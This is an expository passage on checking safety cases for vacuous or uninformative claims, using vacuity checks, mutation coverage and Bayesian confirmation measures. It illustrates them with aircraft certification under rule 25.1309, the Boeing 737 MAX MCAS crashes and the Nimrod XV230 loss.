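Beatty and Bryant called this problem "antecedent failure" in 1994. Beer and colleagues, at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, then gave a more general definition. A specification holds vacuously if one could replace some part of it with anything and the specification would still hold. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) recounts that the IBM group found that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design.

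Nobody can try every possible replacement. Kupferman and Vardi developed a general method in which, for a part that occurs once, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the specification hardest to satisfy. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, apply it to a specification like the one above, which can also be written G(¬request ∨ F grant), with ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or":

1. Replace "grant" with "false". The result is G ¬request, or "nobody ever makes a request".
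2. Replace "request" with "true". The result is G F grant, or "grants keep coming for ever, whether or not anybody asks".

If the system satisfies either of these stronger statements, it satisfies the original vacuously.

The pump has a requirement of the same form, that if the flow exceeds the set rate by a stated margin, the pump stops within a stated time. Replacing "the pump stops" with "false" gives "the flow never exceeds the set rate by that margin". If the testers never force the motor to run fast, this second statement is true in every test, and a pump with no flow checker would pass them all. Ball and Kupferman call this weak vacuity, because it may show only that the system needs more tests. In strong vacuity, the condition cannot arise in the system at all.

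The IBM group reported that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, cite later studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. The later view is more plausible for safety claims, because many of them concern emergencies and the best design may make the emergency impossible. If a motor physically can't run fast, the requirement to stop it when it does holds vacuously, and the patient is better off. A reviewer who finds a vacuous claim should ask whether the design prevents the condition or the testers never produced it.

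The verdict can also depend on how the system is modelled. Gurfinkel and Chechik show that, under the definition by replacement, adding an irrelevant variable to the model can turn a vacuous specification into a non-vacuous one. Their definition avoids this. Checking for vacuity under it can take exponential time, but for an important class of specifications it is no harder than ordinary model checking.

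### When only the claims are available

A reviewer often has the text of the claims and no model to run. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, look for vacuity in the requirements alone. One of their examples has two requirements:

- If somebody presses a button for more than 5 seconds, an assistance function must not then stay off for more than 10 seconds.
- Nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds.

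The two requirements are consistent, but together they mean that the assistance function never has to turn on. Post and colleagues call a requirement vacuous if, given all the others, it is equivalent to a simpler one. They automatically checked more than 200 requirements for ten automotive components at Bosch. Eight components had no vacuous requirements, one had a vacuity, and one was too complex for the program to check. These results are not directly comparable with IBM's much higher 20%, because the figures measure different things. The IBM figure also describes first runs, whereas Post and colleagues think that manual reviews remove most vacuities.

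Under this definition, claims about backup safeguards will often look vacuous. Suppose a safety case contains the claims "the valve never leaks" and "if the valve leaks, an alarm sounds". The second claim is vacuous because the first rules out a leak. But the engineers added the alarm because they were not certain about the valve. A logical check treats every claim as completely true, even though the claims in a safety case are only well supported. A reviewer therefore shouldn't delete a claim about a backup just because the check finds it vacuous.

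### Changing the system instead of the claim

Mutation coverage changes the system and keeps the specification fixed, the reverse of a vacuity check. One version flips the value of a single signal in a single state of the system and checks the specification again. If the specification still holds, it doesn't cover that signal in that state. Removing a safeguard is a large mutation of this kind.

A tautology, such as "the valve is open or it is not open", should cover nothing, because no change to the system can make it false. Zero coverage is about the closest formal equivalent of an empty claim. Chockler and colleagues criticize an earlier algorithm partly because it counted some states as covered by a tautology.

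Mutations can also delete states altogether. A specification about all of a system's behaviours still holds after any deletion, even one that leaves no behaviour at all. The free-flow claim therefore remains true if a reviewer removes the pump's motor, just as a motionless train satisfies a ban on harm. The safety case also needs a claim that becomes false when the motor is removed, such as "the pump delivers the set dose within a stated margin".

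Chockler and colleagues apply mutations only to things the system controls, because a circuit's designer can't delete inputs from the outside world. Likewise, a reviewer can remove the pump's valve but not the nurse who hangs the pump too high. To test a domain assumption, the reviewer must instead delete the assumption and check which claim no longer follows. Without the assumption that nobody hangs the pump above the stated height, the free-flow claim is still true, but it no longer supports the claim that gravity can't cause an overdose.

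Automatic checks of this kind can produce too many results. In *Attention-based Coverage Metrics*, Chockler and Kupferman report that industrial tools had only partly adopted mutation coverage. One reason they give is that users have to filter the "typically overwhelming number" of mutations that the specification doesn't cover. A safety case has far fewer safeguards than a chip has signals, but people have to judge the removal of each safeguard themselves.

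### Discriminating evidence

So far the tests have compared claims with designs. The fourth compares a claim C with an item of evidence E. A reviewer estimates P(E|C), the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|¬C), the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the two are close, the evidence hardly helps to decide whether the claim is true. The effect follows from Bayes' theorem:

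P(C|E) = P(E|C) P(C) / [P(E|C) P(C) + P(E|¬C) P(¬C)]

Here P(C) is the probability of the claim before anyone sees the evidence, and P(C|E) is its probability afterwards.

Suppose the claim is that a pump is adequately safe, and the evidence is a signed review of the hazard log. A team with a safe pump would have a signed review with probability, say, 0.9, and a team with an unsafe pump would have one with probability 0.8. If the probability that the pump is safe was 0.5 before the review was considered, the review raises it to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53.

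For the free-flow claim, the evidence might be a bench test in which 59 valves hold at the stated height with the motor off. If one valve in 20 leaks, a batch of 59 would pass with a probability of about 0.05. If the claim is true, the probability of a pass might be 0.9, allowing for false leak reports from the test rig. With a prior probability of 0.5, a pass raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025), or about 0.95.

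Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby included this kind of comparison in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety cases that puts more weight on evidence and the search for doubts. They recommend "confirmation measures", which express how strongly evidence supports a claim. The table gives two of these, named after John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Ellery Eells, along with the ratio of P(E|C) to P(E|¬C).

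| | Signed review (0.9 against 0.8) | Valve test (0.9 against 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim, starting from 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Eells: probability after minus probability before | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Keynes: natural logarithm of probability after divided by probability before | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 18 |

For a single claim with a fixed starting probability, choosing a different measure from the table doesn't change how items of evidence rank. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to AI, reports Bloomfield and Rushby's finding that all the measures can be written in terms of P(C|E) and P(C) alone.

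Eells's and Keynes's measures differ in how they treat the opposite claim. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends a symmetrical measure, so that the user has to consider how evidence could disprove a claim as well as support it. Eells's measure is symmetrical, so the valve test counts 0.45 for the free-flow claim and 0.45 against its opposite. Keynes's measure gives 0.64 for the claim but 2.25 against its opposite.

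Evidence cannot confirm a claim that is true by definition. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) gives the example "People over 18 are adults", which needs no confirmation because its truth depends on how a government defines "adult". Similarly, if "safe" means "does not cause harm", let C be the claim that a safe system does not cause harm. P(C) and P(C|E) are then both 1 whatever the evidence E is, so Eells's measure is always zero.

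More evidence of the same kind soon adds little. After evidence E₁, further evidence E₂ multiplies the probability of the claim C by P(E₂|C, E₁)/P(E₂|E₁). If the team tests the same 59 valves again on the same rig, everyone expects them to pass, so both probabilities are close to 1 and a pass barely changes the probability of the claim. A test of worn valves on a different rig is harder to predict, so a pass adds more.

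P(E|¬C) is the hardest term to estimate because a claim can be false in many ways. If one valve in 200 leaks instead of one in 20, a batch of 59 would pass about 74% of the time even on a perfect rig, and the test would raise the probability of the claim from 0.5 to only about 0.57. Reviewers therefore have to decide how large a fault they want to detect before they can give a number. For "adequately safe", they would first have to decide what kind of fault to consider. The result also depends on the starting probability. The likelihood ratio of 18 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.95, but raises 0.1 to only 0.67.

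The test also measures how well evidence supports a claim, which is different from how informative the claim is. Ten years of use by a million patients without a serious injury would be strong evidence that a pump is adequately safe, but an engineer still couldn't tell from that claim which valve to fit. Rushby, who supports probabilistic methods, concedes that there is no really satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess arguments that fall short of proof.

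### Arguing the opposite

People tend to look for support for what they already believe, so they easily overlook how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. To counter this confirmation bias, *Assurance 2.0* requires an active search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. One way to find them is to write a counter-case, a safety case for the opposite claim. The finished case should record both the defeaters and the answers to them.

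If a defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the developers add a sub-claim that denies the defeater. If it only weakens the reasoning, they suggest that the developers show it in the diagram as a source of doubt and state how much confidence remains after they have dealt with it. How to calculate that confidence is still a research topic, and in many cases people simply judge that the doubt is no longer significant.

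Writing a counter-case also helps to show whether a claim is informative. Someone arguing against the free-flow claim would try to make insulin flow with the motor off, by raising the pump, wearing out the valve or cracking the reservoir to let air in. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) gives "The train is safe" as an example of a claim in an Assurance 2.0 case. Someone arguing against that claim would first have to work out how a train can hurt people. They might well find something important, but they would be doing the hazard analysis themselves.

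The search for defeaters has no natural end, and a short list may mean either that the case is strong or that nobody looked very hard.

### Requirement quality

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 also gives general criteria for well-written requirements. Each requirement should be, among other things, necessary, unambiguous, singular (about one thing only), feasible and verifiable. "The pump is adequately safe" is ambiguous, covers every hazard at once, and gives a tester nothing to verify. The free-flow claim comes much closer to meeting these criteria, but nobody can verify it until a number replaces "a stated height".

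These criteria are mostly about individual sentences. The templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in 2021 add a check on how a whole set of requirements relates to the claim above it. The check has three parts:

- C₁, the original claim, is that the system has some property.
- C₂, which replaces it, is that the system meets a set of requirements R.
- A side claim, which justifies the replacement, is that the requirements in R are well-defined, complete and valid.

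For the pump, C₁ might be "the pump does not over-infuse", and R might be the requirements on the keypad, the dose limit, the flow checker and the valve. These requirements are well-defined once every "stated" limit has a number, complete if they cover every cause of over-infusion, and valid if meeting them prevents it. The side claim makes explicit the step W, S ⊢ R, from the domain assumptions and the specification to the requirement. A reader who disagrees with that step can identify which of the three qualities is missing.

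The A320's rule for deploying its spoilers was well-defined, and engineers could verify that the software followed it, but the rule was not valid for a fast landing on a flooded runway, as happened at Warsaw.

Rushby reaches a similar view of verifiability from DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software. One of their objectives is that the high-level requirements be verifiable. He calls a statement of this kind a "confidence claim". He points out that it increases confidence that engineers can properly check whether the software requirements match the system requirements, but doesn't itself show that they match.

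Completeness is the hardest quality to establish. The removal test finds safeguards that have no claim, but not hazards that have neither a claim nor a safeguard. Bloomfield and colleagues examined their own templates in two workshops, where people from the Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters.

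## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX: a numerical limit on failure

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards applies to almost every system on a large airliner, from the flight controls to the seat-back screens. It limits how often a deadly failure may happen and bans any that a single fault could cause. Engineers can check a design against these rules and find that something is missing, even though the section doesn't require any particular safeguard.

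### The rule and its hazard classes

The current text of the rule comes from *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an amendment by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The amendment has been in force since 26 September 2024. The rule covers "failure conditions", which are states of the aircraft caused by failures or errors and are much like the hazards in a safety case. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Every catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure.

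The regulation defines "extremely improbable" in words, as something nobody expects to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. The usual figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from guidance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule, sets a limit for each class of failure condition.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit in words | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
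|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, or much more work for the crew | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

Under the ban on single failures, engineers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. The FAA admits that it removed this ban from 25.1309 by accident in 1970. Manufacturers continued to observe it, and a separate rule kept it for flight controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has had the ban in its own version of 25.1309 since 2003, but the FAA restored it to the American version only in 2024. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017,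 its version of 25.1309 contained only the limit on probability.

The two agencies' rules now match closely, with a few differences in wording. In one clause, EASA writes "redundancy" where the FAA writes "fault tolerance". The FAA chose its term because "redundancy" might be read as requiring a particular design, and it wants the rule to state what a system must achieve.

### Where one in a billion comes from

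British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde in the 1960s and for the general requirements that followed. The FAA recounts their reasoning:

1. A severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly a tenth of these accidents came from faults in the design of aircraft systems. Systems on a new aircraft should therefore cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per hour.
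3. Adding up the probabilities of every catastrophic failure condition was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 of them and gave each an equal share.

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

All three inputs were rough, and the last was chosen for convenience. The FAA has kept the result because it considers aircraft designed this way acceptably safe.

The limit applies to each failure condition separately. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, for a total of 75 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.075 times on average in that period, which fits the phrase "extremely improbable". A hundred such conditions would together cause, on average, seven or eight accidents. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

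### From the limit to a second channel

Suppose that losing a flight-control function would be catastrophic, and that the function depends on a single channel made up of a sensor, a computer and a motor. If the channel fails once in 100,000 hours, its failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 10,000 times the limit. The single-failure ban also rules out this design, and would even if the channel were far more reliable.

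The engineer adds a second channel that can do the whole job alone. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail during a one-hour flight is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the limit. On a ten-hour flight, each channel has a probability of about 10⁻⁴ of failing, so the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁸ per flight, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which leaves no margin.

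The calculation also leaves out common-cause failures, which would disable both channels together. If 1% of a channel's failures also hit the other channel, the probability becomes

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 10⁻⁷

The first term makes up almost all of the total, and the design exceeds the limit by a factor of 100. A third identical channel won't help if the same events disable all three. To meet the limit with two channels on a one-hour flight, the engineer has to ensure that no more than about one failure in 11,000 affects both.

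The FAA lists many possible common causes, including fires, leaking fluids, lost power, maintenance mistakes and a sensor that supplies several systems. It counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two channels that share a power supply therefore break the single-failure ban, however low the calculated probability that both fail. The engineer can give them separate power and run their wires through different parts of the aircraft. Separate power and wiring do not protect against a mistake in software that both channels run. That protection requires channels of different design, though both designs may still implement the same mistaken requirement.

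A backup can also fail without anyone noticing, and the 2024 amendment mainly addresses this problem. For catastrophic failure conditions that take two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that more fault tolerance would be impractical. The hidden failures must have a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and once one has happened, the failures that could then cause the catastrophe must have a combined rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. The overall limit of 10⁻⁹ still applies, so if the visible failure has a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the hidden one can have a probability of at most 10⁻⁴. A backup that itself fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour would then need a check about every ten hours, which suggests testing it automatically when the crew switches on the power.

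The FAA gives the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004 as an example. Two failures, one of them hidden, allowed a thrust reverser to deploy in flight. The FAA then ordered a third lock on the reverser, so that a catastrophe would require three failures.

### A function that relied on one sensor

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new engines changed how it handled, and Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too large.

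The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it.

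Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. The limit for that class is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 25.1309 allows a single failure to cause a major failure condition. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter and a single sensor would have been unacceptable.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained the classification in a September 2019 report. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, pull back on the controls, correct the trim and, if the movement continued, follow a standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It had tested this assumption in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that would trigger the movement. In a real flight, the same reading also shook the control column to warn of a stall and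 set off warnings about airspeed and altitude.

A US House of Representatives committee found further evidence against the assumption. It reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines allowed manufacturers to assume a response within four seconds.

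MCAS had also changed during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, explains that Boeing designed the software for tight turns at high speed and then modified it for low speeds, which changed it from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". The panel suggests that poor communication may partly explain why nobody dealt with the consequences. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes the panel's finding that the FAA's specialists on the project were too few and had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS.

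In their October 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. These included Boeing's assumptions about pilots, which the investigators noted were wrong even though they followed industry guidelines. Other factors included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its absence from manuals and training. Boeing was not solely at fault, since a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on that aircraft.

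Investigators disagree more about the second crash. The Ethiopian report of December 2022 names the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause. The NTSB agreed that these commands belonged in the probable cause, but objected that the report included too little about the crew, who in its view could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. This objection matters much less for the hazard class than for judging the pilots, because the class depends on what crews can reasonably be expected to do.

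### Why the strict requirement never applied

A reviewer could have applied the exclusion and removal tests to MCAS before it flew. The claim "no single failure makes MCAS push the nose down repeatedly" rules out the design that Boeing built. For the class Boeing chose, the claim was that MCAS does this no more than about once in 100,000 hours, which rules out only a version with an unreliable sensor.

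After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares the two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. MCAS can't identify the faulty one, but two sensors are enough because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS for the rest of the flight. Removing the comparison, as the removal test requires, would make the claim about single failures false. Under the class "major", there would have been no such claim. One reasonably reliable sensor would have satisfied the remaining claim, so a reviewer who checked the design against it would have found nothing missing.

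The low hazard classification also reduced checking. Under the FAA's current guidance, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions generally need a detailed safety analysis. For a major failure condition, a design review and a good service record may be enough if the system resembles an earlier one. When engineers underrate a hazard, they therefore do less of the analysis that might have exposed the mistake.

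The single-failure ban probably wouldn't have made a difference even if the FAA had kept it in 25.1309, because it covers only failures that someone has already classed as catastrophic. The separate rule for flight controls required the aircraft to remain capable of "continued safe flight and landing" after any single failure. That can depend on what the pilots do, so the assumption that they would respond quickly could satisfy that rule too.

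Boeing was in effect using the crew as a second channel. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours. If failing to recover is catastrophic, meeting the limit of 10⁻⁹ requires crews to fail no more than once in 10,000 false readings. A false reading is known to have activated MCAS on three flights before regulators grounded the aircraft. Two of them crashed. The third crew recovered, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, on the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before its crash. If crews failed only once in 10,000 times, the probability of at least two of the three failing would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The second crash came four months after the FAA issued a directive on how 737 MAX pilots should deal with a runaway stabiliser.

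The crew was also a poor backup because it wasn't independent of MCAS. The false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off alarms that made it harder for the crew to work out what was happening, so the sensor was a common cause of failure for both. Boeing's simulator test left out the alarms, so its result was not discriminating evidence, because a good result was likely whether or not pilots could cope with the real failure.

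Like the A320 that landed at Warsaw, MCAS did what its specification required, and the error lay in a domain assumption, in this case about pilots. This assumption did more damage than an ordinary one because it helped determine which requirement applied. A safety case could have stated the hazard class as a separate claim: "If MCAS activates because of a false sensor reading, an ordinary crew will regain control before the aircraft is in danger." Testers could then try to disprove that claim by putting ordinary crews in a simulator with all the alarms sounding.

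### What the regulators changed

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed its process for certifying a new version of an old aircraft, which covers the changed parts and whatever the changes affect. The panel judged that this process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how the crew interacts with the systems. It also warned that regulations can't cover every situation in a complex aircraft, so complying with all of them "does not necessarily ensure safety". It wanted designers to remove hazards from the design first and to rely less on pilots. The House committee made a similar point about compliance, noting that both Boeing and the FAA had maintained that the 737 MAX met the rules.

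In 2020 Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA's 2024 guidance asks manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise a failure and can reasonably be expected to act in time, using simulator or flight tests if necessary. It also asks them to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. Manufacturers must also identify and justify the assumptions behind their analyses. In 2014, three years before the 737 MAX entered service, the NTSB had recommended that the FAA train its engineers to insist that manufacturers identify and justify these assumptions for new technology.

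Part of the old approach remains. The FAA says that nobody can yet put a useful number on crew errors. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analysis may treat the crew's action as successful. Engineers then calculate the probability of a hardware failure to nine decimal places, but assign a probability of 1 to the pilots' success. The tests of crew response now matter a great deal, because no later step in the calculation corrects for results that are too optimistic.

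### Whether evidence can support the figure

Nobody can establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing a whole system. If failures occur at a constant rate, it would take about three billion failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the rate is within the limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to accumulate them. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about safety-critical software in 1993.

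Engineers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of the system's parts. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for one channel takes only about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a manufacturer can collect from components already in service. Multiplying two such rates gives 10⁻¹⁰, but this assumes that the channels fail independently, and the example above allows no more than one failure in 11,000 to affect both. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, an engineer would have to observe about 33,000 channel failures, none of them shared. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, this would take 3.3 billion hours of channel operation, so engineers who calculate the figure this way lack evidence for independence instead of for the failure rate.

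Engineers can partly make up for this by looking for shared causes directly. They trace the power supplies, inspect each zone of the aircraft where systems lie close together, and ask what a burst tyre or a fire would reach. These checks can give good reasons to believe that two channels are independent, but they don't provide the data needed to derive a figure of one in 11,000.

The FAA is cautious about the figure too. It says that data on component failures are usually not precise enough for accurate estimates, and that a calculated probability up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. A calculation that meets the limit is some evidence of compliance, but it may not be enough, and it isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The FAA no longer relies on the calculation for jammed flight controls. Manufacturers generally couldn't show that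 jams were extremely improbable, so they must now assume that a jam will occur and show that the aircraft can still land. The only exception is a jam just before touchdown, where the manufacturer must reduce the risk as far as practical.

The figure also leaves out design mistakes, such as a wrong requirement, because they have no failure rate comparable to a sensor's. For complex systems the FAA relies on "development assurance", a disciplined process of checking requirements, design and software. Like the numerical limit, this process is stricter for more severe failure conditions.

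Supporters of the rule can point to the low rate of fatal airliner crashes, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review put at a worldwide average of one in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. That record reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control as well as 25.1309, so it can't confirm a probability of 10⁻⁹ for any particular failure. It is better evidence that the whole system of rules and practices works. One failure condition can also depart far from such an average. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix MCAS.

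The figure is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. Even if every input is wrong by a factor of ten, the calculation shows that one channel is far from enough and that a shared power supply cancels most of the benefit of a second channel. Applying the single-failure ban takes even less data. An engineer who knew that a false activation of MCAS could bring down the aircraft could have identified the violation by seeing on the drawing that MCAS took its reading from one sensor.

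## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that assumed safety

Finding the hazard that destroyed RAF Nimrod XV230 also required no probability calculation. Fuel could reach a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression. On 2 September 2006, fuel reached the pipe during a mission over Afghanistan, and the aircraft exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet, maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, had had a safety case since 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

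### How the fuel met the pipe

The pipe, called the cross-feed duct, carried hot air and could reach about 400 degrees. It ran through the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment low in the fuselage that the crew could not reach in flight. The Review traces the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning system that used the duct during flight in about 1979, and fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

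Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, with a leaking pipe coupling as the next most likely source. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, after the Review, and its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains the overflow. A relief valve just forward of the bay could expel fuel when a tank was too full. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the aircraft and re-enter through joints and seals.

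If that happened, no part of the aircraft had failed. The valve released fuel as designed, and the duct was hot because the crew were using it normally. A safety case that covered only component failures would have missed this fire, even if its failure rates were accurate.

### How the safety case came about

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The Nimrod had by then been flying for over 30 years. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of its safety case, and the MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

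BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the cross-feed duct, H73, was in both groups. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems had written little more than a vague recommendation to do further work. According to the Review, the company deliberately kept the number of unfinished hazards from its customer at the 2004 handover meetings. The MOD team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The MOD team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

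The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have corrected many of the errors. But in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. Even those who knew about it would have had trouble consulting it, because only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access.

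Haddon-Cave found that all this reflected a common assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed.

Thirty years of flying is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose the refuelling equipment fitted in about 1989 caused one fatal fire in the fleet every 30 years on average. The probability of no such fire in the 15 years to 2004 would still be e^(−15/30), or about 0.61. If the equipment were harmless, the probability would be 1. For someone who started with even odds, 15 years without a fire would therefore raise the probability that the equipment was harmless only from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.61), or about 0.62. Even this overstates the evidence, because the RAF used its Nimrods much more heavily from the late 1990s.

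There had also been warnings. The Military Aviation Authority mentions three earlier Nimrod accidents, including one in which the crew ditched the aircraft because they could not put out a fuel-tank fire. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, the air-conditioning duct connected to the cross-feed system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

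### The claims and the tests

Haddon-Cave sums up the message of the Nimrod safety case as "safe". The Ministry of Defence's *Tornado Safety Case* (2004), written for an RAF combat aircraft in the same period, shows how such a claim could look in full. Its top goal is "MoD Operations of the Tornado operational weapon system are acceptably safe". The sentence would work equally well for the Nimrod or a warship if only the name were changed, and readers can't tell from it that a compartment containing a hot duct needs fire suppression.

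The more detailed claims about the fire are a mixture. The table compares them with the aircraft and applies the removal test.

| Claim | What was true of the aircraft | Would removing a safeguard against the fire make the claim false? |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is safe | Fuel could reach a hot duct in a bay with no fire suppression | Only someone who already knew about the fire risk could tell |
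| The risk from H73 is tolerable | The fire could destroy the aircraft, and the crew had no means of fighting it | Again, only someone who already knew about the fire risk could tell |
| Leaks from fuel pipes are improbable | Couplings were leaking about 30 times a year in 1988 | No, because the claim doesn't cover what happens to fuel after it leaks |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout flight | Yes, if the safeguard is keeping the duct out of use in flight |
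| The hot-air ducts are insulated | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition, and some sections had none | Yes |
| The bay has fire detection and suppression | It had neither | Yes |

The first three claims would have read the same whether or not the bay had any fire protection. The MOD team could have rated H73 "Tolerable" in an aircraft with full insulation and automatic extinguishers, or in one with neither. "Open" and "Unclassified" are just as uninformative about the aircraft, but they accurately show that the safety case was unfinished. A customer who read the log would have seen that 40% of the hazards were open, and known that nobody could properly claim the developers had dealt with them all.

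The claim about leaks was specific enough to check against maintenance records. The safety case put the likelihood of a leak from a coupling at once in a million flying hours. At that rate, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. Even if the figure applied to each coupling separately, and an aircraft had, say, 300 couplings, that many leaks would require about 11 aircraft flying continuously. By 2006, leaks on operational aircraft were occurring about once a fortnight.

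The last three claims were informative but wrong. Anyone could have disproved them by asking a crew when they used the duct, or by opening the bay to look for insulation and extinguishers. An informative claim makes a missing safeguard easy to find, but somebody still has to compare the claim with the aircraft. The false claim about fire suppression probably did more harm than no claim, because a reader who believed it had less reason to worry about how a fire might start. The Military Aviation Authority makes this point too.

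Even if the insulation had been perfect, the claim about it would have needed a threshold that engineers could test, as with the subway doors and the infusion pump. The safety case concluded from the insulation claim that the surface of a duct would be cooler than the air inside. A surface at 380 degrees is cooler than air at 400, but it may still be hot enough to ignite fuel.

None of the claims covered the relief valve. The valve and the duct were each harmless alone and dangerous only because of where they were. Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, call this a zonal hazard, meaning an unsafe interaction between systems caused by their closeness. Engineers could not have applied the removal test here, because the Nimrod had neither a claim nor a safeguard to test. They would have had to find the hazard by examining the aircraft compartment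 by compartment.

A claim that covered both sources of fuel might have read: "No fuel, whether from a leak or from the relief valve, can touch a surface hot enough to ignite it." The Nimrod would have failed this in several ways, each suggesting a possible repair. Engineers could have moved the valve's outlet, sealed the joints, insulated the duct properly or stopped using it in flight. The claim doesn't require fire suppression, which would need a second claim about what happens if fuel ignites anyway.

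### Leveson's criticism

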